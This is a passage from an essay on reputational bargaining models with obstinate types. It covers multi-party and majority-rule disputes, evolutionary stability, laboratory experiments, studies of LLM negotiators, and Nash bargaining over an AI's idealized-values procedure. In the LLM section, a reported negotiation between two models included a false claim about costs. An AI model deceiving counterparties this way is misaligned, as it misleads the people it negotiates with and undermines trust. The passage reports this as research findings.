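The strong union waits at first because its reputation is already well ahead of the others. The firm could get 0.8 in total by conceding to both unions, so it loses 5% of that, or 0.04, each year it holds out. While the strong union waits, the firm can hope only for a concession from the weak union, which would gain it 0.2. The weak union therefore has to concede at a rate of 20% a year, instead of the usual 10%, to keep the firm in the contest.

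As a result, the weak union's reputation grows twice as fast as the firm's. Both reputations must reach the strong union's 0.08 at the same moment, but the weak union's would take 10.4 years and the firm's 13.9. The firm therefore has to concede to both unions at the start with probability 0.29. The weak union gains because the firm has a larger dispute with the strong union. If three times as much money were at stake in that dispute, the probability would be 0.58, and the weak union would expect 0.52.

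Linking the disputes makes a difference only when one of the unions has the best reputation of the three parties. If the firm has the worst reputation, its total payoff stays the same, but the weaker union gains and the stronger one loses. If the firm's reputation lies between those of the two unions, the firm always loses. In this example it loses 0.10, and the loss persists as all three probabilities of obstinacy shrink towards zero in the same proportions.

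The firm can't avoid the problem by dealing with the unions one after the other. Even if all three parties start with the same reputation, the firm may have to make an initial concession in the first dispute that it wouldn't have to make if that dispute stood alone. Secrecy about who gave in makes the firm's position worse. A union that learns only that the other dispute has ended becomes less confident that the firm is obstinate, because the firm may have ended it by conceding, which an obstinate firm would never do.

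### Majority rule

Settling any of these disputes requires both sides to agree, so neither can bypass an obstinate opponent. Under majority rule, the others can leave an obstinate party out. Suppose three legislators are dividing a budget and any two can pass it. If one of them seems likely to insist on 0.6 of the budget, the other two can take half each, which is more than the 0.4 that either could get by joining the obstinate one.

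According to Fanning and Wolitzky, Ma proved that a party may benefit from a lower reputation for obstinacy, because more winning coalitions will then include it. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite work by Eraslan and colleagues on a three-party war of attrition under majority rule, in which the central party can do worse than in two-party bargaining. If the budget needed all three votes, the other two legislators would have to wait for the obstinate one or give in.

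## Where do obstinate types come from, and can they be cultivated?

All the models so far begin with a few people who never give way, however much they lose by it. The models don't explain why such people exist or what they insist on, though the outcome often depends on it. Economists have looked for the origin of obstinate types in evolution and in the ordinary interests of rational people.

### How obstinacy survives in a population

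*Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2003) models a population of obstinate and rational types who meet at random and bargain. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, all types have the same preferences over agreements, but the model subtracts a little from rational types' payoffs because their behavior is more sophisticated. A mix of types is stable if they all do equally well and would do better than a small group of newcomers of any other type.

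A population of only rational types isn't stable, however small the cost of being rational. Suppose one member in a million is a newcomer who always insists on 0.6. Rational types can imitate the newcomers, so both do about equally well in bargaining. The newcomers' only disadvantage is that two of them can never agree, but they rarely meet each other. In every negotiation they avoid the cost of being rational, so they do better overall and multiply. They stop multiplying when they meet each other so often that they lose as much from deadlock as they save by not being rational.

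Abreu and Sethi's main result is that if a stable population contains people who insist on a share a, it must also contain people who insist on 1 − a. For example, if some people insist on 0.6, others must insist on 0.4. These modest people keep out greedier newcomers, because someone who insists on 0.6 agrees with them at once, while someone who insists on 0.7 never does. Without them, the greedier newcomers could have an advantage. Their contests last longer, so a rational person imitating them would concede later, when conceding is worth less. The newcomers therefore lose less by being unable to concede.

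As a rough illustration, suppose that everyone is equally patient, being rational lowers a person's payoff by 0.001 per negotiation, and two modest people who meet split the surplus equally. Rational types imitate the greedy demand. The table shows the mixes in which all three kinds of people do equally well.

| Greedy demand | Insist on the greedy demand | Insist on the modest share | Rational | Each expects |
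| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.3% | 10% | 90% | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 1.8% | 1% | 97% | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 27% | 0.3% | 73% | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 81% | 0.2% | 19% | 0.05 |

In the second row, a modest person gets 0.4 from nearly everyone, without delay. A rational type also averages 0.4 against nearly everyone, but gets 0.6 from a modest person, where another modest person would get 0.5. That extra 0.1 in one negotiation out of 100 just offsets the cost of being rational. A newcomer who insisted on 0.7 would never agree with the modest 1% and so would lose 0.006, more than the 0.001 that people who insist on 0.6 lose through deadlock.

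The abstract of an earlier version, *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, describes the same pattern. Stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the whole surplus, and obstinate types are most common near both extremes.

If more people become obstinate without changing their demand, the increase reverses itself. If a fifth of those demanding 0.6 in the second row were obstinate, the obstinate ones would expect about 0.37 while everyone else still expected 0.40, so their numbers would fall. But nothing reverses a shift to extreme demands. In the last row, everyone expects a twentieth of the surplus, and a few newcomers who insisted on half would not spread. Rational types would imitate them until a demand for half was no longer very convincing, and in four meetings out of five the newcomers would face someone who insists on 0.95 and get nothing.

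Other assumptions about evolution lead to a more hopeful conclusion. In *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, people look at a random sample of past demands and respond according to some rule. Only a population in which everybody demands half resists every new rule.

### Rational people who can't compromise

Obstinate people may also just have more to lose from a compromise. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a 2019 model by Deepal Basak in which each party has a private reservation value, either low or high. A share at or above this value is worth its face value, but any smaller share is worse than no deal. A buyer with a reservation value of 0.6 would rather have no house than pay more than $17,000 for it, and so never concedes to an owner who wants more than that.

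Every party in Basak's model is rational. Basak assumes that the high value is more than the party would get in Rubinstein's game, but still leaves the other side enough if that side's value is low. The only equilibrium is then the familiar war of attrition, in which parties with high values always demand exactly that share and parties with low values imitate them for a while before conceding.

Basak's model avoids the many equilibria of earlier models with private values because a reservation value doesn't affect how a party weighs time against money once its share is large enough.

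*Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak, 2022) gives a political reason for such a loss. Two leaders are negotiating a trade deal, and voters lean towards one of them. If that leader compromises further than the voters will tolerate, a rival can use it against her in the next primary, and the deal is worth nothing to her. When both leaders know which way voters lean, they agree immediately on terms that she can barely defend at home.

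Bluffing becomes possible if each leader has a small chance of not knowing what voters think. A leader who knows that voters are against him can still exaggerate how angry his supporters would be, because the other leader may not know this, and a war of attrition follows. Basak proves that if ignorance becomes rarer while everything else stays fixed, the leaders again agree almost at once. But however rare ignorance is, there are cases with intolerant enough voters in which one leader never gives in immediately, even when he knows that voters are against him.

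In Abreu and Gul's model, obstinacy is rare. Here one leader always has a good reason to refuse, and it is rare only for the bargainers not to know which one. The argument depends on voters ignoring small compromises and punishing large ones. If they punished small ones too, Basak notes, the other side might be able to wear down even a leader with angry voters.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, prove a much more general result about games repeated a fixed number of times. One of their examples is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 6 and the other gets 0. Fully rational players who know when the game will end defect in every round. Kreps and three colleagues showed in 1982 that they will instead cooperate in nearly every round if there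 is a small chance that one of them is committed to "tit-for-tat", cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

Weinstein and Yildiz replace the committed player with a "twin" who can do anything and only wants the highest total payoff. Tit-for-tat is still the only plan that makes sense to the twin. The twin doesn't know its own payoffs, and believes that its choices make a real difference to them only if the opponent is one of several unusual types. So it plans for those types, even though it thinks it will probably meet an ordinary opponent. If the twin has a 1% chance of existing, the unusual types together need only a one in 10,000 chance. The same construction works for any other plan.

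So any pattern of behavior is consistent with maximizing one's payoff, given suitable beliefs. Fanning and Wolitzky think this lends some support to models with a wide variety of obstinate types. But it is weak evidence about actual people, since the required beliefs are very intricate and few bargainers are unsure how much they want money. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that large departures from the usual payoffs are sometimes necessary. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, reputation has no effect if everyone's payoffs are known to be close to the usual ones.

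### When the other side can see how tough you are

In all these models, bargainers have to infer the other side's character from what it does. A bargainer's toughness can be worth much more if the other side can see it directly.

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) assumes that agents may recognize each other's strategies. Obstinate agents demand the same share from everyone, while sophisticated agents adapt to whomever they meet. If the size of the surplus is certain, evolution favors obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and everyone ends up splitting the surplus equally.

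Sophisticated agents encourage greed in others, because their best response to someone certain to hold out for 0.8 is to accept 0.2. People who hold out for 0.8 therefore do well when there are many sophisticated agents, and people who hold out for 0.9 do even better. Both get nothing when they meet people who insist on half. Sophisticated agents do persist when the size of the surplus is uncertain enough, since a fixed demand may then exceed the surplus.

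*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows that in the ultimatum game, where one party makes a single offer and the other can only take it or leave it, evolution eliminates tough responders unless proposers can observe their commitment. Suppose a responder is committed to refusing anything below 0.4. A proposer who sees this will offer 0.4. A proposer who doesn't see it might offer 0.1, which a flexible responder would accept but the tough one has to refuse. In a different game, where the parties make demands in two stages, toughness survives and can waste almost all the surplus.

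Toughness can also be a feeling. Experiments suggest that people overvalue what they already own and exaggerate the fairness of their own side's case. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, find that such biases can survive in a population where the more profitable ones spread, if the opponent can observe the bias and adjusts to it.

To see how, suppose that the surplus from selling a house is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $10,000, and that the parties split equally whatever gain they perceive. Each then gains $2,500 on average. Now suppose the owner is so attached to the house that selling it feels like losing an extra $2,500, and the buyer knows this. If the surplus is $6,000, they perceive a gain of only $3,500. The buyer gets half of that, $1,750, and the owner gets the other half plus $2,500 for the attachment, or $4,250. Sales with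 a surplus below $2,500 fall through, but even counting those, the owner makes $3,281 on average, while the buyer makes $1,406.

Even a slight attachment of $100 is profitable. The owner misses only sales with a surplus below $100, which costs 25 cents on average, and makes an extra $50 on every other sale. Heifetz and colleagues (2007) treat this as a general principle. A disposition affects its owner's payoff directly, through the owner's actions, and indirectly, by influencing what others do. They find that evolution will generically produce dispositions of this kind.

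But buyers can become tougher too. If a buyer feels an extra loss of $2,500 from paying, half of all sales fall through and each side makes only $1,875. Neither side can do better by changing alone. For example, an owner with no attachment would make $1,406 against this buyer, as would one with an attachment of $5,000. Heifetz and Segev similarly identify a class of bargaining procedures under which everyone eventually becomes moderately tough.

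Such a population might still not last if people could acquire any preferences, not just more or less toughness. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that when everyone can observe everyone else's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. If a population wastes a quarter of the surplus, newcomers can do better than existing members by recognizing one another and making every worthwhile deal among themselves, while treating existing members as those members treat each other.

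Dekel and colleagues found that when players can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with actual payoffs. An unusual preference then doesn't affect how others behave, so it can only lead its owner to choose worse actions. An AI that could read people's values would therefore make changing those values more worthwhile.

A person can be tough by following a simple rule as well as by having unusual preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds players who just commit to an action, and the preferences that earlier models predicted are then no longer the only stable ones. Penalizing complicated strategies can restore the earlier predictions, and such a penalty also matters in Abreu and Sethi's model.

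Learning a little more about the other side's character doesn't always make bargaining more efficient. Suppose that 2% of buyers and 1% of owners are obstinate, and that both sides demand 0.6 of the surplus, so they waste 0.10 of it. If a public report divides the owners into two equal groups, with 0.5% obstinate in one and 1.5% in the other, the waste is 0.05 with the first group and 0.15 with the second, so the average stays at 0.10. If the report instead divides the buyers into equal groups with 1% and 3% obstinate, the waste is 0.20 with the first and 0.07 with the second, and the average rises to 0.13. *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining* proves that information about the weaker side (here the owners) doesn't change average efficiency and information about the stronger side (here the buyers) reduces it, unless the information can reverse which side is stronger.

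### Pretending and changing

If the other side can't tell the difference, people who pretend to be obstinate do slightly better than people who really are, because a pretender can still concede. Sanktjohanser calls this advantage the "option value of concession".

The loss from being obstinate depends on how common obstinacy is. When both sides demand 0.6 and are equally likely to be obstinate, the loss grows from 0.0004 at a probability of 1% to 0.013 at 10%, 0.14 at 50% and 0.34 at 90%. The first people to become obstinate therefore lose almost nothing, but the loss rises steeply as more people do.

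Sanktjohanser finds that obstinate people are at a similar disadvantage when they can choose their own demands. In one example with a 10% chance of obstinacy, both types sometimes ask for 1/3 and sometimes for 4/5. A rational party expects 0.371 and an obstinate one 0.362. If both sides ask for 4/5, being unable to concede reduces the obstinate party's payoff by only 0.00004, because the contest lasts so long that the 1/5 from conceding at the end is worth almost nothing today. An obstinate party who asks for 4/5 when the other side asks for 1/3 loses much more, 0.024, because conceding would have brought 2/3.

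This equilibrium breaks down if 90% of people are obstinate. The risk of deadlock is then so high that an obstinate party would rather ask for 1/5, which is compatible with both demands. Sanktjohanser shows that if both sides behave alike, only two outcomes remain as the share of rational parties approaches zero. Either everyone asks for half and agrees at once, or the obstinate parties ask for almost everything and get almost nothing. People who cultivate obstinacy therefore have good reason to keep it moderate, but the model doesn't guarantee that they will.

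A person who changes in secret also gives most of the benefit to others. Suppose there are a million buyers, 1% of whom are obstinate, facing owners who are equally likely to be obstinate. If one more buyer becomes obstinate and owners learn the new total, every rational buyer expects about 0.00002 more. The buyer who changed gets the same small gain but loses 0.0004 by being unable to concede, so each buyer would prefer that somebody else change. But if a buyer can prove the change to the owner, a rational owner has no reason to hold out, and the buyer gets the full 0.6 at once.

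So far these comparisons have used the values people had before they changed. By those values, a buyer who never accepts a price of $18,000 gives up 0.4 of the surplus. But a buyer who has acquired a reservation value like the one in Basak's model would prefer no deal to paying $18,000, and would not regret the deadlock.

The two standards can disagree about whether a change was a gain. The owner and buyer who have both come to feel an extra loss of $2,500 now make $1,875 each in money instead of $2,500, so the change has cost each of them $625. Judged by their new feelings, the old arrangement would be worth nothing to them on average, because the extra loss would cancel the $2,500. The new one is worth $625 to each, because they now trade only when the surplus is large enough to make up for both losses. Both would therefore pay to keep a change they would once have paid to prevent.

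## Do people and AI negotiators behave as the model predicts?

The model's predictions depend on how likely each side thinks the other is to be obstinate, which nobody can observe in real negotiations. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the probability. They tell subjects that some opponents are computers that insist on a fixed share, then see whether people copy the computers.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in *Bargaining and Reputation: An Experiment on Bargaining in the Presence of Behavioural Types*. Two players simultaneously claimed shares of a surplus. If the claims added up to more than the surplus, each player repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in.

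The subjects did copy the computers, claiming more than half much more often than subjects who knew there were no computers. Some instead opened by claiming only a third, which avoids conflict with anyone who wants two-thirds. These subjects resemble the modest people in Abreu and Sethi's stable populations.

The model was less accurate about how aggressively people bargain. Subjects made aggressive demands too often, and their conflicts lasted longer than predicted. Many subjects either didn't see that a greedy demand usually weakens the bargainer's position or didn't care.

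### Copying the computer

*The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* tests the theory with ordinary alternating offers. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen recruited 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who played 2,180 games. The surplus shrank by 10% after every refusal. Two rational players who each knew the other was rational would agree at once, and the first proposer would get 53%. In some sessions, each subject had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always insisted on 70%.

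Excluding the first three games, when subjects were still learning, 45% of people's opening demands were for exactly 70%. In games without computer players, only 11% of opening demands were for more than two-thirds, even though the screen had the same button for demanding 70%.

Some delay is reasonable when a subject hears a demand for 70%. Of every 100 opponents, 25 are computers that make this demand, and about 34 of the 75 people make it too. A subject who hears it should therefore raise the estimated chance of facing a computer from 25% to a little over 40%. Instead of accepting the remaining 30% immediately, the subject could demand 70% in return and accept 30% a round later if that fails. This is worthwhile if the opponent gives in at least 15% of the time, and more than half of the opponents who demand 70% are people, who may give in.

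In other sessions, either player could walk away, and each would then get a third of the surplus. That is slightly more than the 30% a computer offers, so by Compte and Jehiel's argument nobody should imitate a computer. Imitation mostly stopped, with only 13% of opening demands at 70%, and the average delay between two people fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

This is good evidence that most of the people who demanded 70% were building a reputation, because someone who is greedy by habit would have demanded 70% in both versions. When Heggedal and colleagues told subjects after each game whether their opponent had been a person or a computer, the frequency of 70% demands changed by less than one percentage point, so subjects weren't just using the computers to hide their greed.

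Between 10% and 13% of opening demands were for more than two-thirds even where subjects had little or no reason to demand so much. Heggedal and colleagues attribute these demands to "homegrown" obstinate types. Excluding those types, about a third of subjects were imitators when there were computers to imitate. But not all the homegrown types were really obstinate. In games with neither computers nor outside options, only half of the subjects who opened with such a demand made one again on their next turn to propose. The others look more like Wolitzky's soft types, who sound tough at first and later give way.

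### Where imitation and efficiency fall short

If a tenth of people are obstinate anyway, rational people should be able to gain by imitating them even without computer players, but they didn't seem to try. In games without computer players, 11% of opening demands were for more than two-thirds when nobody could walk away, and 10% were when both sides could.

Heggedal and colleagues suggest that subjects had no shared idea of what an obstinate person would demand. A person who insists on 70% gains only if the other side believes obstinate people insist on 70%. When the experimenters allowed only two demands, 50% and 70%, the frequency of 70% demands rose by 15 percentage points without computers, but the increase was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. They didn't measure beliefs directly, so the explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the model applies best where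 obstinacy takes a familiar form, such as a union's customary demand.

The outside options also did not save a significant part of the surplus. People agreed sooner, but they walked out more often than the theory predicts. With computers and outside options in the game, pairs of people lost 11% of the surplus on average, and more than four-fifths of this loss came from walking out.

Many of those who walked out gave up money. In the sessions without computers, the demands that made someone leave at once averaged 61%, so these people turned down 39% on average and took 33% instead. Compte and Jehiel's rational types would never do this, but people who dislike unequal deals might, because walking out gives both sides the same amount.

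### Fairness as a kind of obstinacy

Someone who refuses to take less money than the other side is an obstinate type with a moderate demand. By the logic of Myerson's theorem, selfish people should imitate such a person if they might otherwise get less than half.

*A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning and Kloosterman, 2017) tested this with 236 students at the University of Virginia. One player made all the offers for dividing 100 chips, which lost 5% of their value after each refusal. In every round, the responder stated the smallest offer they would accept. Other students played the one-offer ultimatum game, where a selfish responder has no reason to hold out.

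When the chips were worth the same to both players, 20% of responders in the ultimatum game held out for at least half. With repeated offers, 57% did so in the first round. Presumably about as many people cared about fairness in both games, so most of the difference comes from people who would have taken less if they had to. These people held out for slightly more than self-interest justified, because a selfish responder who expects an offer of 50 in the next round should accept anything above 47.5 now.

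The difference was clearer when each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder. Splitting the money equally then means giving the responder 75 chips, which the proposer has good reason not to offer. The table shows averages over the last five of ten games, with payoffs in units of one chip's value to the responder.

| | Ultimatum game | Repeated offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
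| First offer, in chips | 55 | 70 |
| Smallest acceptable first offer, in chips | 36 | 72 |
| Responder's payoff | 47 | 71 |
| Proposer's payoff | 100 | 72 |
| Surplus realized | 80% | 95% |

With repeated offers, 76% of agreements gave the responder exactly 75 chips. Proposers who started lower usually raised their offers after a refusal, while most responders kept the same minimum. This is very close to what the theory predicts.

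In several earlier tests of the Coase conjecture, where a seller didn't know how much a buyer was willing to pay, opening prices rose when the players were more patient or had more time, though the conjecture predicts that they should fall. Fanning and Kloosterman think fairness may have confounded these results, because a seller can also refuse a price that seems unfair. Both sides might then have been obstinate, which would make it a different game from the one the conjecture describes.

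Fairness helps people agree only if they share an idea of what is fair. Fanning and Kloosterman describe a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, in which two people had 12 minutes to divide the probability of winning a prize. One person's prize was worth three times as much as the other's. Some pairs agreed on a 50% chance each. Others gave 75% to the person with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. If each person sincerely insisted on the rule that favored them, their claims would add up to 125% and they would never agree.

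### Holding back from commitment

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let people bind themselves to a demand, as in Schelling's examples, whereas people in the reputational model have to pretend to be bound. In Jena, 288 students played an ultimatum game over 12 euros for 16 rounds, with a new opponent each time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

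In one version, the responder could first make a binding and visible promise to refuse anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should choose 10 euros, since a selfish proposer would then settle for the remaining 2. Nobody chose 10, and most responders committed to about half. In the ordinary ultimatum game, seven proposers tried to keep 10 euros or more, a total of 39 times, so shyness alone doesn't explain why no responder asked for that much.

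The promises still helped responders, who by the last round were earning about 2.30 euros more than in the ordinary game, while proposers earned roughly the same. Responders gained because agreement was 21 percentage points more likely.

When both sides could bind themselves, nearly everyone eventually committed to 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair agreed. These players learned to avoid the incompatible commitments that Schelling warned about.

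Embrey and colleagues' subjects were more aggressive than the model predicts, while the students in Jena were less aggressive. One possible reason is that the computers in Embrey's experiment gave people a greedy demand to copy. The students in Jena had no such example, and settled on half. Chlaß and Miettinen also think that people reward an opponent who leaves them some freedom to choose, and punish one who leaves them none. A responder who expects this has good reason to commit to less than 10 euros.

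### What laboratory stakes can't show

The model's best-known result, that the parties' shares approach the Rubinstein split as obstinacy becomes very rare, is almost impossible to test in a laboratory. Experimenters can add obstinate opponents, but they can't remove subjects who are already obstinate. If even one subject in twenty is really obstinate, the probability of obstinacy is far above the one in a million at which patience and moderate demands would almost entirely determine the outcome.

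The stakes were also small. The median subject in Jena earned 11 euros, and subjects in Virginia earned about $26 on average, so they lost little by punishing a greedy opponent or holding out a bit longer to see what happened. People might put up with more unfairness when a house is at stake, or with less when the dispute is about their country or religion. The experiments tested neither possibility, because the subjects were dividing small sums of money and had no cause to defend.

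Delay is also different in the experiments than in real disputes. In these games, a delay shrinks the amount on the screen by 5% or 10%, and the session ends within an afternoon. A strike or a lawsuit can use up savings and make people angrier, and the negotiators may have to explain a concession to supporters. The experiments are better evidence of whether people understand the reason to imitate an obstinate bargainer than of how long they would continue to do it.

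### Rigid by habit or for a reason?

Researchers now run similar bargaining games with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some hardly move from their opening price. That alone doesn't show they are building a reputation, because an LLM may just tend to repeat prices. A negotiator building a reputation should hold out when doing so could make the other side give in, and stop when it can't, as the students in Oslo and Copenhagen did.

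In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini) bargain over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same house.

They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and used it to calculate a Concession-Rigidity Index, the fraction of the negotiation that lies outside the period of fastest concession. The index is near 1 if a party makes its concessions in one short burst and near 0 if it concedes steadily. A rational type in Abreu and Gul's model would score near 1, because it keeps to its demand and then gives in all at once.

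| Bargainer | Index as buyer | Index as seller | Median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.64 | 0.72 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.01 | 0.58 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.39 | 0.61 | $228,500 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.22 | 0.74 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.11 | 0.56 | $226,300 |

The index measures when a party concedes, not how much. The GPT-4.1-mini buyer typically opened at $225,000 and bought the house at that price, so the seller gave up the whole surplus. Shah and colleagues nevertheless interpret this buyer's score of almost zero as over-compliance.

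A better test of habit is whether the models responded to their bargaining position. Shah and colleagues varied how much time pressure each side faced and how good its alternatives were. With details of the house in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. This looks like habit, since a seller thinking about the buyer's next move would hold out for more when it could wait.

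Other studies find more passivity than stubbornness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game where three players trade colored chips. The LLMs proposed generous trades that their partners usually accepted. In the medium-difficulty version, the LLMs achieved up to 62% of the possible gains, about the same as the people's 59%.

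Both did worse than a special-purpose program that used Bayes' rule to estimate what the chips were worth to the other players. This program proposed trades that favored itself, and groups of three copies of it achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains. But it assumed that anyone who refused a trade would have lost by accepting it, so a player who refused good trades to look tough could probably have exploited it. Qian and colleagues did not test this, because each group contained only one kind of player.

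In *SidConArena* (2026), an LLM holding a scarce item that several others wanted accepted the first offer without asking for another. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) finds that LLMs can work out what the other side wants but don't reliably use this to get better terms. Final agreements depend heavily on the opening offers. A high opening demand can therefore win better terms against such a model, but not because the model has concluded that its opponent will never give way.

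Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their evidence is weak because they tested only four small models from one company. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that more capable models realize more of the surplus and are less likely to agree to contracts that lose them money.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) tests two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, in negotiations of up to six messages. When two copies of the same model bargained with full information, 17 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and in 13 of those the model asked for more than it had just proposed. With less precise information, only 5 of 30 negotiations included a final offer, and the model raised its demand in two of them.

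These models respond to circumstances, but Abreu and Gul don't predict that a negotiator will raise its demand at the last moment. A model that suddenly asks for more has shown that it isn't an obstinate type. It is using the deadline, much as a proposer does in an ultimatum game. One match between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 also included a false claim about costs. That is closer to imitating an obstinate type, because a seller who exaggerates its costs is pretending that it can't accept less.

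No LLM in these experiments was told, as Heggedal and colleagues' subjects were, that its opponent had a given chance of being fixed on one demand. The experiments therefore can't show whether an LLM would copy such an opponent, or stop copying it once the other side could leave.

Habits could still matter in the way the model describes. Suppose one bargaining program in 100 never lowers its price, because of how its developers trained it. To a buyer, that program is an obstinate type, and the owners of the other 99 can gain by telling theirs to ask for the same price.

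## Does obstinacy still pay when an AI bargains over idealized values?

Sellers can gain by imitating a bargaining program that never lowers its price only because buyers can't tell them apart from the program. If an AI knew people's idealized values, pretending to be uncompromising would be pointless, but actually being uncompromising might still win someone a larger share.

People would have to agree on such an AI's procedure before it could run, so there are two bargains. In the first, governments, companies and voters argue in real time about how the AI should settle conflicts between people's values. In the second, inside the procedure, a simulated delegate for each person bargains for that person's idealized values.

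### Bargaining over the procedure

The first bargain meets all the conditions of the reputational models. Suppose two governments insist on different procedures. Delay hurts both, because neither gets the benefits of the AI while they wait and a less careful rival might build one first. Neither government knows whether the other's red lines are real, and either could give in at any time. A government that would settle for less therefore has reason to imitate one that wouldn't.

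*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes a possible case. A limited AI has shut down all competing projects and takes orders only from the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The members agree on a goal for a more powerful AI but would like to check it for flaws first. If a new political movement took over any of the five countries, it could block the plan permanently, so the members may have to act before they finish checking. In effect, they face an uncertain deadline like the one in Fanning's model. A member that wanted to change the goal could threaten to let time run out, and the others couldn't be sure it was bluffing.

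Arbital offers a reason to hope that this bargain would be easier than most. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron might still agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence. Similarly, people who disagree about morality might agree on a method for settling moral questions before anyone knows what answers it will give. Alice then can't easily persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's values and ignore Bob's, because Carol doesn't know whose values will turn out closer to her own. Alice and Bob also have less to gain from a long fight if neither can predict which procedure would favor them. But a group that knows its values are uncompromising may be able to guess which procedures would favor such values, and it has a reason to hold out for those procedures.

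### Bargaining inside the procedure

The delegates, by contrast, exist only in a computation, so the AI can work out where their negotiations would end without making anyone wait. If the AI knows everyone's idealized values, a delegate for someone who would accept half the surplus can't pass for a delegate for someone who wouldn't. And a delegate that faithfully represents a person doesn't separately decide when to concede, because it prefers whatever that person's values rank higher.

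A designer could bring back the war of attrition by making the delegates bargain in simulated time without seeing one another's values. Nobody has an obvious reason to do this, because such contests can waste much of the surplus. Without this setup, the delegates have nothing to bluff about, and the result depends on people's real values and the rule for combining them.

Any bargaining rule needs a disagreement point, the payoffs it assumes if the parties fail to agree. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives two reasons why this point matters: an agreement has to leave every party at least as well off as the disagreement point, and a party that gains little from agreeing is in a stronger position. In the house sale, failing to agree simply meant no sale, but for simulated delegates the designer has to choose the disagreement point.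 The paper considers several candidates, including doing nothing, giving each party its worst available result, and letting a randomly chosen party decide.

### What Nash's rule gives an uncompromising person

Suppose, for example, that the AI uses Nash's rule, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The rule measures gains in utility, a scale on which each party ranks gambles by their average value.

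Ruth and Sam have to divide a surplus of 1, and both get nothing if their delegates don't agree. Sam values any share in proportion to its size. Ruth cares only about getting at least 0.7, so her utility is 1 if she does and 0 if she doesn't. If the AI has to choose a definite division, it gives her exactly 0.7, because a smaller share would reduce the product of their gains to zero and a larger one would take more from Sam without helping her.

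The AI could also hold a lottery that gives Ruth 0.7 with probability p and otherwise gives Sam everything. Ruth's gain is then p, and Sam's is 1 − 0.7p. The product p(1 − 0.7p) is largest when p is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Ruth's average share is then 0.5, the same as if she were as flexible as Sam.

She does better if she would rather have no deal than fall short. Let her utility be −K when she agrees to a division and gets less than 0.7, while no deal still counts as 0. Her gain from the lottery is then p − K(1 − p), and the product is largest when

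p = (1 + 1.7K)/(1.4(1 + K))

This reaches 1 when K is 4/3. From that point on, Ruth gets 0.7 for certain, even though the AI could hold a lottery and isn't mistaken about anything. When K is 4/3, raising her chance from 0.71 to 1 triples her gain, from 1/3 to 1, but reduces Sam's only from 0.5 to 0.3.

The same calculation works for other demands above one half. If Ruth wants at least a, she gets it for certain once K reaches (2a − 1)/(1 − a).

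| Smallest share Ruth values | Her chance of getting it when K is 0 | K needed to get it for certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 98 |

When K is 0, Ruth's average share is one half in every row, so a high threshold alone wins her nothing extra. She gains because she ranks a compromise below no deal, like the leaders in Basak's model whose voters won't tolerate compromise. Other leaders in that model could imitate them, but nobody here can imitate Ruth.

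Fear of ending up with nothing has the opposite effect. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, when parties divide something certain by Nash's rule, a party does worse the more it dislikes risk. Suppose Ruth instead values a share at its square root, so that a quarter of the surplus is worth half as much to her as all of it. Nash's rule then gives her only 1/3 of the surplus. She would lose a lot of utility if a deal giving her even a small share fell through, so the rule gives her a smaller share.

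Ruth's advantage also depends on the disagreement point. In the case where she wants at least 0.7, a coin toss might decide whose wishes the AI follows if the delegates fail to agree. Ruth then takes 0.7 if she wins, and Sam takes everything if he wins. No other arrangement would be better for both of them, so Nash's rule leaves the coin toss in place, and Ruth's average share is 0.35 however large K is. Her strong aversion to compromise no longer helps her, because failing to agree now exposes her to the result she dreads.

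### A parliament of delegates

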